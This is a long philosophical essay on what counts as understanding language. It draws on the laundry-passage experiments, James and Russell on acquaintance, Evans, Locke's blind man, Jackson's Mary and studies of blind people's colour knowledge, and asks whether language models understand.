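# What counts as understanding language: acquaintance, knowledge of relations and felt coherence

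## Being presented with words and understanding them

To understand language is to grasp what words and sentences mean, which takes more than being able to hear or repeat them. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what this involves. In 1890 William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, described three candidates. One is acquaintance, the direct awareness of a thing or quality, such as a sighted person has when seeing blue. Another is what he called knowledge-about, which is knowing a thing through its relations to other things. The last is felt coherence, the feeling that words belong together and make sense, whether or not they do. An adult reading a newspaper usually has all three at once, so it is hard to tell from ordinary reading which of them matters.

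### The washing-clothes experiment

In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played 52 people a tape of a short passage that many of them found baffling, although its words were familiar and its sentences grammatical. It began, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First, you arrange things into different groups", and continued with advice about piles, facilities and the cost of mistakes. InThinking's student page *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* describes the design. Eighteen people read on an instruction sheet beforehand that the passage would be about washing clothes, seventeen learned the topic only after the tape had finished, and seventeen never learned it. Everyone rated their comprehension from 1 to 7, then had five minutes to write down as much of the passage as they could. Two judges independently scored each attempt against a list of 18 "idea units" that the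 researchers had fixed in advance.

A later article, *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, reports that listeners who knew the topic beforehand gave much higher comprehension ratings and recalled much more than the other listeners. Learning the topic afterwards did not make up for not knowing it beforehand.

The effect also appears in reading. Wiley and Rayner (2000), in *Effects of titles on the processing of text and lexically ambiguous words*, had 32 students read four vague passages on a screen, two with titles and two without, while a device tracked their eyes. The laundry passage always came last, and afterwards the experimenters unexpectedly asked the students to recall everything they could from it. Those who had seen its title wrote down an average of 9.3 of its nouns verbatim, compared with 3.4 for the others. The students did not skim when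 they had no title. Across the four passages, they took about a second longer per passage without a title, went back over earlier text more often (17 times versus 13) and spent longer on the last word of each sentence, where readers tend to fit the sentence to what came before.

The people who weren't given the topic knew the vocabulary, and as Wiley and Rayner point out, each sentence is grammatical and coherent in itself. They also knew about laundry, as nearly every adult does. *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* describes how little they could learn from the sentences alone. The "things" can go into groups, so they aren't fixed in place, and they can go into piles, so they are probably not spheres, but the reader can't tell what they are or what the procedure is. With the title, the reader can tell that the things are clothes and that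 the "groups" in one sentence are the "piles" in the next. The title therefore shows people both what the words refer to and how the sentences relate to one another. Unfortunately, the experiment does not separate these two effects, and much of the philosophical argument is about that separation.

People who learned the topic after the tape did worse than those who had it from the start, although both groups could have used it to guess details such as "sort the clothes" without remembering them. This suggests that the title does more than help people guess. InThinking raises two other doubts, that the groups may have differed in their experience of doing laundry and that nobody could observe whether listeners were using their knowledge of laundry during the tape. The first seems minor given Wiley and Rayner's result with different people. The second is a real limit, because the activated-knowledge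 explanation is inferred from ratings and recall.

### Sentences and subjects

The title helped people understand the sentences, but they learned nothing about laundry from it. A person can follow every line of the passage without knowing why wool shrinks in hot water, and a launderer who speaks no English may know all about wool but be unable to follow a word. Understanding a sentence is different from understanding a subject, though each can help with the other. Bransford and Johnson's listeners needed their existing knowledge of the subject to make sense of the sentences, and most people learn most subjects through sentences.

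Philosophers who write about understanding are often concerned with understanding a subject. According to *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), they start from the commonsense thought that to understand something is to see how it fits together. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, because a person can see more or fewer of the connections. It also takes more than knowing separate facts. A person can memorise that wool needs cold water and that whites need a separate load, but knowing what heat does to wool fibres and to dyes lets them work out what to do with a garment that no rule mentions.

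### Language models

Bransford and Johnson's listeners who heard sentences without being told the topic mostly reported that they had not understood them. Language models pose the reverse problem, because they produce good sentences but people disagree about whether they understand them at all.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In pretraining, the network works through text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue almost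 any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours the kind of answer people want. Many current systems also take in images, and developers connect them to outside tools or robots. Chen and colleagues regard tool use, as in Toolformer and ReAct, as a form of direct contact with the world.

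A language model's training objective explains how its weights came to have their values, but finding out what the trained network does with a sentence takes experiments on the network. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing but predict tokens, and therefore understands nothing. Rejecting this argument gives no reason to think that language models do understand.

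### Which system, and which target

The question "Do language models understand language?" is also imprecise. Chen and colleagues propose that every claim of this sort take the form "system S understands target T" and specify both S and T. The target might be the meanings of words, English syntax, or some other part of language, and a system might do well on one and badly on another.

A claim about understanding also needs to specify which system it is about. The system might be a class of models, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or a model together with the person coaching it through a problem. If GPT-4, one of OpenAI's earlier models, solves a logic puzzle only when a person prompts it through the steps, one can say that GPT-4 understands such puzzles when it has help, or that the pair understands them, leaving open whether either member does alone. People raise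 similar questions about a student with pencil and paper, or about a scientific community that understands something no single scientist has fully in mind. Commercial products make the system harder to identify, since what looks like one model may pass questions to several.

### What understanding consists in, and what is evidence of it

Here, a criterion of understanding is something that understanding consists in or requires, while evidence of understanding is anything that gives a reason to think it is present. People easily confuse the two because in everyday life they usually judge understanding by behaviour. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has understood a paragraph asks for a summary, and seldom needs to decide whether giving the summary constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it.

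In the case of the laundry passage, recall is surely only evidence of understanding, since a listener with a poor memory might follow every sentence and forget most of it five minutes later. The comprehension ratings are less straightforward, because they report how well the passage seemed to make sense. If understanding consists in felt coherence, the ratings come close to measuring understanding itself. On any other view, they are listeners' testimony that they understood, which may be mistaken.

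The distinction matters more for machines, because what counts as good evidence of understanding in people may not be good evidence in machines. Chen and colleagues cite the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. Such a score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who score well generally also have relevant experience and can handle unfamiliar cases. GPT-4 had never practised law, and its score may not have reflected the same ability to generalise. More broadly, Millière and Buckner argue that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. A model may succeed because the test questions were in its training data, or because a superficial pattern happens to correlate with the right answers. Failure is just as inconclusive, because an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested can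 cause it.

Some philosophers would reject the distinction. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, draw on Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty to argue that understanding is something people attribute to one another because it helps them predict behaviour without tracing the mechanism that produces it. On this view, the useful question about a language model is when attributing understanding to it helps, and asking whether "real" understanding lies underneath adds nothing. This fits how readily people credit each other with understanding on little evidence. It fits less well with the listener who hears about groups and piles and notices that the passage makes no sense, even though nobody else is trying to predict anything. A defender could reply that the listener is predicting their own behaviour, but that seems a roundabout way to describe being confused.

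### Four things an account can appeal to

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. The first has decoded the system's internal layers and found features that correspond to anxiety. The second points to its excellent test results. The third asks what it was trained on and whom it has dealt with, and the fourth asks whether it ever feels anxious. The scientists could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. Chen and colleagues use the example to show that such a dispute cannot make progress until each side says what it takes understanding to be. The scientists' evidence corresponds to four things that an account of understanding can appeal to: internal models, abilities, history and experience. Internal models and abilities each support an account of their own, and history and experience are extra requirements that one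 can add to either account.

An account based on internal models defines understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation that preserves the structure of the subject. An account based on abilities defines it by what the system can do, such as use a word properly in varied contexts or answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. These accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Chen and colleagues cite a system that learned from taxi routes and predicted routes well, although the street map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets. The system understood something about the city if we judge it by its ability to predict routes, but it looks much worse if we judge it by the accuracy of its internal model.

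Each account has trouble with cases that suit the other. A representation that never affects behaviour seems not to count as understanding, and most people would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they regularly misapply it, whatever a brain scan showed. An ability, however, always covers more cases than anyone has tested. Researchers try to address this by testing unfamiliar cases, which also distinguishes a program that uses a formula for falling objects from one that looks up stored answers. But it is often hard to judge how far a success generalises without examining how the system works internally, and anyone who defines understanding by abilities is then relying on internal models, at least as evidence.

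History matters when neither a system's internal workings nor its behaviour settles what its states are about. For example, if an image classifier labels a picture "class 949", we can find out what it has recognised by looking at the photographs that people put in that class during training, which are of strawberries. To illustrate the role of experience, Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl has no idea yet what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't yet experienced love, not that she has the wrong definition of the word. Chen and colleagues caution that perhaps only a person who has loved can build the right internal model of love, in which case the experience would lead to understanding but wouldn't be what the understanding consists in.

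They take a pluralist position and recommend choosing an account to suit the purpose. Performance may be what matters in a tool, while history and experience may count for more in a therapist. This is sensible advice for someone designing a test or deciding whether to deploy a product. It helps less with the older question of what, if anything, is missing when a person can talk fluently about colour but has never seen any, because a definition can be useful to an engineer without answering that question.

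James's three candidates do not fit neatly into this scheme. Felt coherence is a matter of experience. Knowledge-about fits best with internal models, but researchers usually test for it by checking which inferences a person or system can draw, which is an ability. Acquaintance is harder to place because it could concern either history or experience. Someone who requires it for understanding "blue" may mean that the speaker must at some time have been in contact with blue things, or that the speaker must know what seeing blue is like. A language model connected to a camera could arguably meet the first requirement, but whether it would meet the second is an open question.

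## Acquaintance as a condition of understanding

Whether anyone can understand "blue" without acquaintance with blue depends partly on what acquaintance is. James and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell did the most to give the word its philosophical use, though they meant slightly different things by it. James used it for one of two contrasting kinds of knowledge. Russell made acquaintance a general requirement for understanding, and argued for it.

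### James's two kinds of knowledge

In *The Principles of Psychology*, James says he knows the colour blue when he sees it, the flavour of a pear when he tastes it, an inch when he moves his finger through it and a second when he feels it pass, but he cannot explain any of them. Nor can he pass this acquaintance on to anyone who lacks it. No description will let a blind man guess what blue is like, and James can at most tell his friends where to go and how to act so that they will probably have the experience. Noticing that a pear is sweeter than a quince, or that it softens as it ripens, goes beyond acquaintance and is knowledge-about.

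John Grote, a moral philosopher at Cambridge, had already drawn the distinction in 1865 in *Exploratio Philosophica*, which James cites together with the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. Many languages have separate verbs for the two kinds of knowledge, such as *connaître* and *savoir* in French. Helmholtz thought that communicable knowledge was the more important kind. According to Raleigh's *The Recent Renaissance Of Acquaintance*, Helmholtz granted that familiarity with a sensation is as certain and precise as knowledge gets, but thought it useless as a basis for science because nobody can put it into words. Russell later ranked acquaintance above knowledge that can be communicated.

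James calls acquaintance and knowledge-about "relative terms", meaning that the same thought can count as either, depending on what one compares it with. Someone who notices that a wine is sour knows something about it compared with someone who merely tastes it, but is only acquainted with it compared with a chemist who can name the acid. James finds the same pattern in ordinary sentences, where the subject names something already familiar and the predicate adds something known about it. Most speakers have a mixture of the two kinds of knowledge, so it is often a mistake to ask which one a speaker has. But some speakers lack one kind entirely. For example, a person who has never seen any colour has not even a faint acquaintance with blue.

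James's list of things that people must know by acquaintance or not at all includes kinds of relation as well as simple qualities. He says he could not tell a philosopher what makes distance the relation it is, or how it differs from other relations. If he is right, knowledge-about can't entirely replace acquaintance. Anyone who knows that one town is north of another must know what being north of something is. More facts may help with that, but every fact about how things are related involves some relation, and James thinks a person has to know the most basic relations without words, as they know blue.

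Elsewhere in the same book James is stricter. *Russellian Acquaintance Revisited* (Proops, 2014) quotes passages in which James holds that people can think only about things they are already acquainted with. James also calls a congenitally blind person's knowledge of blue "hollow and inadequate". Studies of blind speakers are directly relevant to this claim. Proops argues that Russell developed his view partly in reply to James. Russell agreed that thought has to start from acquaintance, but he held that it can extend to things we are not acquainted with.

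### Russell's principle and the argument for it

In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1910–11), Russell also takes acquaintance to be direct awareness, but he limits it to sense-data, universals and possibly oneself. Sense-data are colours, noises and the like as they appear to someone, and universals are general qualities and relations such as yellow or *before*. Tables and other people are excluded because a person is directly aware only of how they look, sound and feel. Unlike James, Russell came to hold that acquaintance does not come in degrees, and Proops dates his explicit statement of this view to 1914.

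Russell held that a person can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything that makes it up. A proposition here is what a sentence expresses, for example that Antony loves Cleopatra, and its constituents are things and relations, not words or mental pictures. Russell distrusted the theory that people think about the world through ideas in their heads. He complained that it makes ideas a veil between people and things, and that nobody has explained how an idea comes to be about one object rather than another.

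His argument, with its assumptions spelled out, goes like this:

1. Understanding a proposition means being able to suppose it, whether or not one knows enough to judge it true.
2. Supposing and judging relate a mind to several things at once. When someone judges that A loves B, the judging connects that person with A, with love and with B.
3. Nobody can judge or suppose anything without knowing what the judgement or supposition is about.
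4. To know this is to be acquainted with each of the things that the judging or supposing connects with the mind.

The principle follows from these four claims, but Russell hardly argues for the last one. He presents the principle as merely another way of saying that people must know what they are judging about, and thinks it evident to anyone who understands it.

### Bismarck and knowledge by description

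The obvious objection is that people understand sentences about things they have never encountered. If understanding "Bismarck was an astute diplomatist" required acquaintance with Otto von Bismarck, no one except perhaps Bismarck himself would ever have understood it. Most people who have discussed him never met him, and on Russell's view even his friends were acquainted only with certain sights and sounds that they connected with his body.

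Russell answers that an ordinary name usually stands in for a description. Someone who says "Bismarck" may have in mind "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". A sentence of the form "the F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that this thing is G, or in symbols, ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx). Bismarck himself does not occur in that formula. To understand it, a speaker needs acquaintance with whatever F and G involve, such as the concepts of a chancellor and of astuteness, but not with Bismarck. Russell calls knowing about him in this way knowledge by description.

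A description also needs to be tied to something the speaker has encountered. In the Bismarck example, the word "German" provides the tie, since it may bring to mind travels in Germany or the country's shape on a map. Russell contrasts this with "the most long-lived of men". Some man must fit that description, but nobody can learn anything more about him from it. People usually believe Bismarck was astute because of testimony they have heard or read. A speaker who has forgotten nearly everything about Julius Caesar can still use the description "the man whose name was Julius Caesar". Russell writes in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays* that the name in that description is just "a noise or shape" that the speaker knows.

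Two people who discuss Bismarck may therefore have different thoughts. Russell holds that they can communicate because their descriptions pick out the same man, and each knows that there is some true proposition about the man himself, though neither can grasp that proposition directly. This view of shared meaning is surprisingly relaxed, given how strict his account of thought is.

Russell used description for more than famous strangers. Wahl, in *Knowledge by description*, traces the idea to Russell's work on mathematics, where propositions often concern infinitely many objects and nobody could be acquainted with them all. Russell (1905), in *On denoting*, gives the example of the centre of mass of the Solar System at a given moment. Astronomers can work out a good deal about this point, although no one has ever been directly aware of it. James's stricter remarks, taken at face value, would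 mean that no one can think about it at all.

### Does knowing what one is thinking about require direct awareness?

The argument is plausible mostly because it claims that nobody can make a judgement without knowing what it is about. This is hard to deny in the everyday sense of "knowing what". Someone who argues about Bismarck but thinks he was a battleship doesn't know what they are talking about. A student who has read a good biography of him does know, and the everyday claim gives no reason to think that the student must also be directly aware of anything. Russell needs a much more demanding sense of "knowing what" to reach that conclusion.

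Proops shows how unusual that sense is. Russell treats knowing *what* something is as acquaintance with it, and distinguishes this from knowing *which* thing it is. Before an election, a voter may know the eventual winner personally, as far as one person can know another, and still not know which candidate will win. Proops suggests that Russell took this usage from James, who wrote that sensations give us a set of "whats". If so, the claim that everyone accepts shares little more than its wording with the claim that the argument needs.

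The word "about" raises a similar problem because it has two senses. In the loose sense, a judgement about the first Chancellor is about Bismarck, but in the strict sense it is only about its constituents, and Bismarck is not one of them. The principle holds in the strict sense, but then, as Wahl points out, it is wrong to say that anyone has descriptive knowledge of the Queen of England, because they only have knowledge about certain properties. Wahl thinks Russell meant to keep the loose sense as well, so that people can know truths about things with which they are not acquainted.

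Bar-Elli (1989), in *Acquaintance, knowledge and description in Russell*, is less sure that Russell's theory leaves room for this. Thinking that exactly one person was first Chancellor is different from thinking, of a particular person, that he was. Someone could think the former even if the empire had never had a chancellor, and then the thought would be about nobody. Bar-Elli's solution is to treat describing objects as more basic than Russell allowed. He argues that the idea of a judgement being about an object makes no sense for a mind that can know objects only by acquaintance.

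Russell's remark that knowledge by description ultimately reduces to knowledge by acquaintance contains a better argument for the principle. Suppose a speaker explains "chancellor" as "head of a government" and "government" in terms of ruling and obeying. Each explanation uses further words, so for explanation to end, the speaker must understand some words without a description. Russell argues in this way about the relation *before*. People know that if one thing comes before another, and that one before a third, then the first comes before the third. This is a general fact, so acquaintance with particular sequences can't account for people's knowledge of it. He concludes that people must be acquainted with *before* itself. James had similarly held that people know the basic relations by acquaintance.

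That argument shows that not all understanding can come from descriptions, but not that direct awareness is the only alternative. A person might understand "before" because they draw the right inferences with it and can put events in order, and it is hard to say what awareness of the relation would add. But someone who used "blue" faultlessly might still not know how blue looks. The argument from explanation therefore seems stronger for sensory qualities than for relations, although Russell applied it to both.

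A lecture handout, *Russell on acquaintance and the limits of thought* (2011), gives another argument for Russell's restrictions, starting from language. People can't be mistaken about whether they are thinking a thought, so they can't be mistaken about whether a sentence of their own language expresses one. A sentence expresses no thought if it contains a genuine name that stands for nothing. People can therefore understand genuine names only for things whose existence they cannot doubt, which excludes every physical object. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people can always tell whether a sentence expresses a thought. It fails if readers can admire a sentence and later discover that it meant nothing, as they sometimes do.

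### Desdemona, Cassio and logical form

Acquaintance with every constituent may be necessary for understanding a proposition, but it is not sufficient, as Russell's own example shows. *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), discusses Othello's false belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. Since Desdemona does not love Cassio, Othello's belief can't relate him to her love for Cassio. Russell concludes that it relates Othello to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio as separate items.

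This makes room for false beliefs, but Othello could put the parts of his belief together in more than one way, since "Cassio loves Desdemona" has the same parts. In 1912 Russell proposed that believing has a "sense", or direction, that orders its objects. He compared believing to cement, and loving, as it occurs in Othello's belief, to one of the bricks that the cement holds together. When such a belief is true, loving also acts as cement outside the belief, because it actually joins the two people.

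Russell's 1912 theory treats loving as just one of the things Othello combines when he judges that Desdemona loves Cassio. Nothing in the theory stops him from putting Cassio in the place of the relation, and the result would be no thought at all. A person could be acquainted with Desdemona, Cassio and love and still have only a list of three things in mind. Russell therefore added a requirement in his 1913 manuscript *Theory of Knowledge*. To understand a proposition, a person must also be acquainted with its logical form, which in this case is roughly that something has some relation to something. He thought that someone who hears that Socrates precedes Plato has to know how to combine Socrates, Plato and preceding, and that acquaintance with the three of them does not provide this knowledge.

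The Othello example therefore raises two problems. Logical form may explain why Othello has a thought and not a list, but it can't explain which thought he has. "Desdemona loves Cassio" and "Cassio loves Desdemona" have the same form, so he also needs to know who loves whom.

Adding the form creates new difficulties. If the form is one more item with which Othello is acquainted, something has to explain how it combines with the other three. It is also unclear what direct awareness of a form would be like. We would say someone grasped the form if they could tell sense from nonsense and say what would make each sentence true, which looks more like an ability than like seeing blue.

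A passage from the manuscript, reproduced in the online post *Inquiry Into Inquiry • Understanding 1*, also shows a problem with the underlying argument. Russell argues that each constituent must itself enter into the act of understanding, because otherwise someone could understand the proposition without being acquainted with that constituent. This is a reason only for readers who already accept that understanding a proposition requires acquaintance with its constituents. In 1911 he had started from the constituents of a judgement and concluded that people must be acquainted with them, but by 1913 he was using this requirement to decide what the constituents are. The two steps are consistent, but neither can support the other.

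Russell never finished the manuscript. According to Murray, in *Acquaintance with Logical Objects in Theory of Knowledge*, he decided while writing it that it was fundamentally flawed, and his student Ludwig Wittgenstein was central to that decision. *Three Studies of Russell's Neutral Monism (Concluded)* contrasts Russell's confident writing about acquaintance in the first part with his defensive treatment of propositions in the second. In 1917 Russell added a note to the reprint of his 1911 paper, saying that Wittgenstein had convinced him that his theory of judgement was too simple, but that the argument about acquaintance still stood. Russell was only partly right. The principle gives a necessary condition for understanding, so it can still be true if understanding requires more. However, the argument for it relied on the theory of judgement to say what a constituent is, and without some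 replacement for that theory it is unclear what people are supposed to be acquainted with.

### What Evans kept

The British philosopher Gareth Evans revived part of the principle in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). In his version, which Raleigh quotes, a person who thinks about an object must "know which object it is". Evans called this Russell's Principle, although it is considerably weaker than what Russell had defended. It applies to the objects of thought, not to every constituent of a proposition, and it doesn't require direct awareness. Evans required discriminating knowledge, the capacity to tell the object apart from everything else. A person might have this because they can see the object now, would recognise it if they met it again, or know some fact that is true of it alone.

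Evans thus kept the requirement in Russell's argument, which sounds right in everyday terms, but did not equate meeting it with acquaintance. On his version, people can think about tables and other people without first analysing them into appearances, and the student with the biography also meets the requirement. Bar-Elli finds it surprising that Evans treats description as one way of meeting the requirement, because Russell had used it to argue for acquaintance. Bar-Elli's earlier worry also applies, since someone who knows that exactly one thing fits a description may not yet be thinking about that thing.

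Even the weaker requirement may be too strong. Many people know of Bismarck only as some German politician, which doesn't distinguish him from hundreds of others, yet when they ask who Bismarck was, they seem to be asking about him. This may be because they defer to other speakers, using the name for whoever those speakers use it for. Evans's requirement could allow for this if being "the man those people call Bismarck" counts as a fact true of him alone. But then it would exclude very few speakers who had learned the name from someone else.

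### A system that has met only text

Acquaintance should matter most in the extreme case of a system that has learned from text alone and has no camera, microphone or body.

On the strict reading of the principle, the system's main problem may be a lack of consciousness rather than the lack of a camera. Raleigh describes acquaintance as a conscious relation to a particular thing or feature, a description he hopes most philosophers who use the notion could accept. If the system isn't conscious, it is acquainted with nothing, including the words it processes, so it understands no propositions, and adding a camera would not change that. If it is conscious, its understanding depends on what it is conscious of, which can't be determined from the fact that its input was text.

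One could drop the demand for consciousness and count a system as acquainted with whatever it takes in directly. A system given only text has encountered the written name "Bismarck", and on Russell's account people too usually know of Bismarck through testimony. It has also directly encountered some relations, because the words in a text come before one another, repeat and differ. It has not encountered blue, sourness or pain. So it could meet the requirement for sentences about spelling and word order, and perhaps for some about number. It would fail for "the sky is blue", unless it could replace "blue" with a description whose every part it had encountered. "The colour that English speakers call blue" is not yet such a description, because "colour" and "speakers" would have to be replaced in the same way. Whether a description built only from relations could ever be enough is a further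 question. It also arises for people, since Russell later came to think that they know only the structure of the physical world.

Evans's looser version is much easier to meet. A text-only system can produce facts true only of Bismarck and distinguish him from other chancellors more reliably than most people can. It can also single out blue as the colour of a clear daytime sky. If producing and using such facts counts as knowing them, the system knows which man and which colour they describe. But Evans was writing about people, and could assume that the words in their descriptions already stood for things. "The first Chancellor of the German Empire" singles out Bismarck only if "Chancellor" and "German" mean something as the system uses them, and producing the phrase does not establish that they do.

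## Colour words without sight: blind speakers and language models

People become acquainted with colours only by sight, but people who have never seen still hear colour words every day and use them. This makes colour the usual test case for the view that understanding a word requires acquaintance with what it stands for.

### Locke's blind man

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke tells of a studious blind man who had tried hard to understand colour words with the help of books and friends. One day the man boasted that he now understood "scarlet". When a friend asked him what scarlet was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke comments that anyone who hopes to learn such a word from a definition will understand it no better than this man did.

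Locke held that a word means the idea a speaker uses it for, and that a definition conveys an idea by naming its parts. A blind man can learn "statue" from a definition because he knows shapes by touch, and someone who has seen all the colours but never a rainbow can learn "rainbow". The idea of scarlet has no parts to name, so Locke concluded that it can only come through the eyes. He thought that explaining what causes light would not help either, because the cause of a sensation is different from the sensation itself. A blind man told that light is a stream of tiny globules striking the eye would know no more about light than if he were told that fairies were hitting tennis balls at people's foreheads.

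The blind man's answer was quite good. *Aligning sensations* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2026) reports that writers and musicians have paired scarlet with the trumpet far more often than any other colour with any other instrument. Some of them may have got the idea from Locke. But in a recent experiment, 31 people without synaesthesia (a condition in which, for example, sounds automatically produce colours) also strongly matched the trumpet with red, while other participants tended to choose cooler or darker colours for the trombone and French horn. The reason is unclear, though both scarlet and trumpets are rousing, and soldiers on parade used to wear scarlet. The blind man had probably learned from his books and friends something true about how scarlet strikes people who can see it, but this would not have helped him pick out a scarlet coat.

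### What Mary lacks

Locke's blind man knew fairly little about colour, but in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a woman, Mary, who knows everything about it that science can teach. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from lectures on a black-and-white television. She knows all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and everything that follows from them about causes and functions. She can explain, for instance, how light from the sky leads a speaker's lungs and vocal cords to produce "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time.

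Before she leaves the room, Mary knows which things are red, which wavelengths they reflect, and what people say and do when they see them. According to Jackson, she doesn't know what it is like to see red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out his argument that physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, is false. If physicalism were true, Mary would have known everything about human colour vision before she left. But she seems to learn what it is like to see colours, and this includes learning some truths. Many critics accept that Mary gains something when she goes outside but deny that she learns a new truth.

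David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities to recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it. On their view, knowing what red is like consists in having these abilities. Reading does not give people such abilities, just as reading about swimming does not teach them to swim. One difficulty is that people can know what a colour is like without having the abilities. Someone looking at a paint card knows how that exact shade looks, but a minute later may be unable to imagine it or tell it from the shade next to it.

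Earl Conee proposed instead that Mary becomes acquainted with a quality she already knew all the facts about, much as someone might learn everything about a city from books and then go there. This explains the paint card case better, because acquaintance need not last after she stops looking. But Jackson had already argued in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986) that Mary also discovers what other people's experiences have been like all along, which does sound like learning a fact. Jackson nevertheless gave up the argument against physicalism in the late 1990s.

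Jackson and his critics were arguing about physicalism, but their answers have consequences for language. If Mary gains only abilities or acquaintance when she leaves her room, she already knew every truth about colour, and it is hard to see which true sentence about colour she could have failed to understand. Russell could have said that she knew red by description, as the colour with certain causes and effects. If Jackson's original argument was right, she could not fully grasp some truths while she was in the room, such as what other people meant when they said that red looks like *this*.

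### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth learn about colour without seeing it, though none of them knows as much as Mary. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child called Kelli. When they told her to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. For her, "look" evidently meant exploring with her hands. But *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts that young blind children also understand that a person can look without seeing. At four, Kelli knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Locke had suggested that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take yellow to be a texture, and Kelli's knowledge is good evidence that this needn't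 happen.

Research by Bedny (2019) and her colleagues, among others, has found that blind and sighted adults largely agree about which verbs of seeing are similar in meaning. Both groups treat staring as intense and prolonged but peeking as brief, and distinguish a steady glow from the repeated bursts of a flash.

Blind people also know how colours relate to one another. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They put "red" and "green" in roughly the same places as sighted people do on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, but to a lesser extent.

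Kim and colleagues tested the limits of this knowledge by asking about animals, most of which blind people are unlikely to have touched. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The table gives the correlations between the resulting piles, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

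| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed fairly well about shape and texture, but much less about colour. Sighted participants grouped polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos. Blind participants formed no such colour groups, and they didn't agree much with one another either.

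If blind people learned about appearance mainly from what others tell them, we would expect the opposite pattern, because colour was the easiest of the three for sighted people to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, whereas their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, for example that robins have wings and feathers because they are birds. The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only mammal, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. This kind of inference is less useful for colour, because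 knowing that an animal is a bird or a mammal is very little help in working out whether it is white.

A later study tested whether blind people can reason about colour without having to remember the colours of particular things. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments by Kim and other colleagues with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. When asked for the usual colour of a banana, only half of the blind participants said yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and were less sure about two books. They made the same distinction for invented objects, such as a green gem that people on an imaginary island used for power. The two groups also explained objects' colours in similar ways. For things like stop signs, about half of each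 group cited convention, and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

So blind people can know quite well what colours are for and where they come from without knowing that bananas are yellow. Someone who had only memorised sentences would be expected to show nearly the opposite pattern. The samples are small, and the blind participants in the animal study were well educated, averaging 15.5 years of schooling. People who did poorly on animal colours might do better with more familiar things. Kelli knew that her dog was golden and that grass is green.

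Missing acquaintance doesn't explain all the differences. Mary has never seen animals in colour, but she would immediately group pigs with flamingos because she knows that both are pink. Any blind person could learn the same facts. Kim and colleagues can't rule out that colour facts are harder to learn when "white" calls up no memory of white, which would support Locke's case. But even then, acquaintance would help people learn and remember the facts, and might not be necessary for understanding them.

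People can also know an object's colour without using it to compare or group objects. When Connolly and colleagues studied how people judge the similarity of everyday objects, the blind and sighted participants' judgements correlated above 0.88, but the blind participants were less likely to take colour into account, even if they knew the objects' colours. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them into groups. This seems reasonable, since colour rarely helps someone find a lemon by touch. It suggests that colour plays a smaller part in their concept of a lemon than in a sighted person's, however much they know about the word "yellow".

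### What language models recover from text

Language models have had far more written information about colour than any blind person, and in that respect they are more like Mary. By one estimate, a person would need 20,000 years to read what GPT-3 trained on. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models could recover some of the structure of perceived colour from text alone, so a system that has only read about colours can evidently learn that red is closer to orange than to green.

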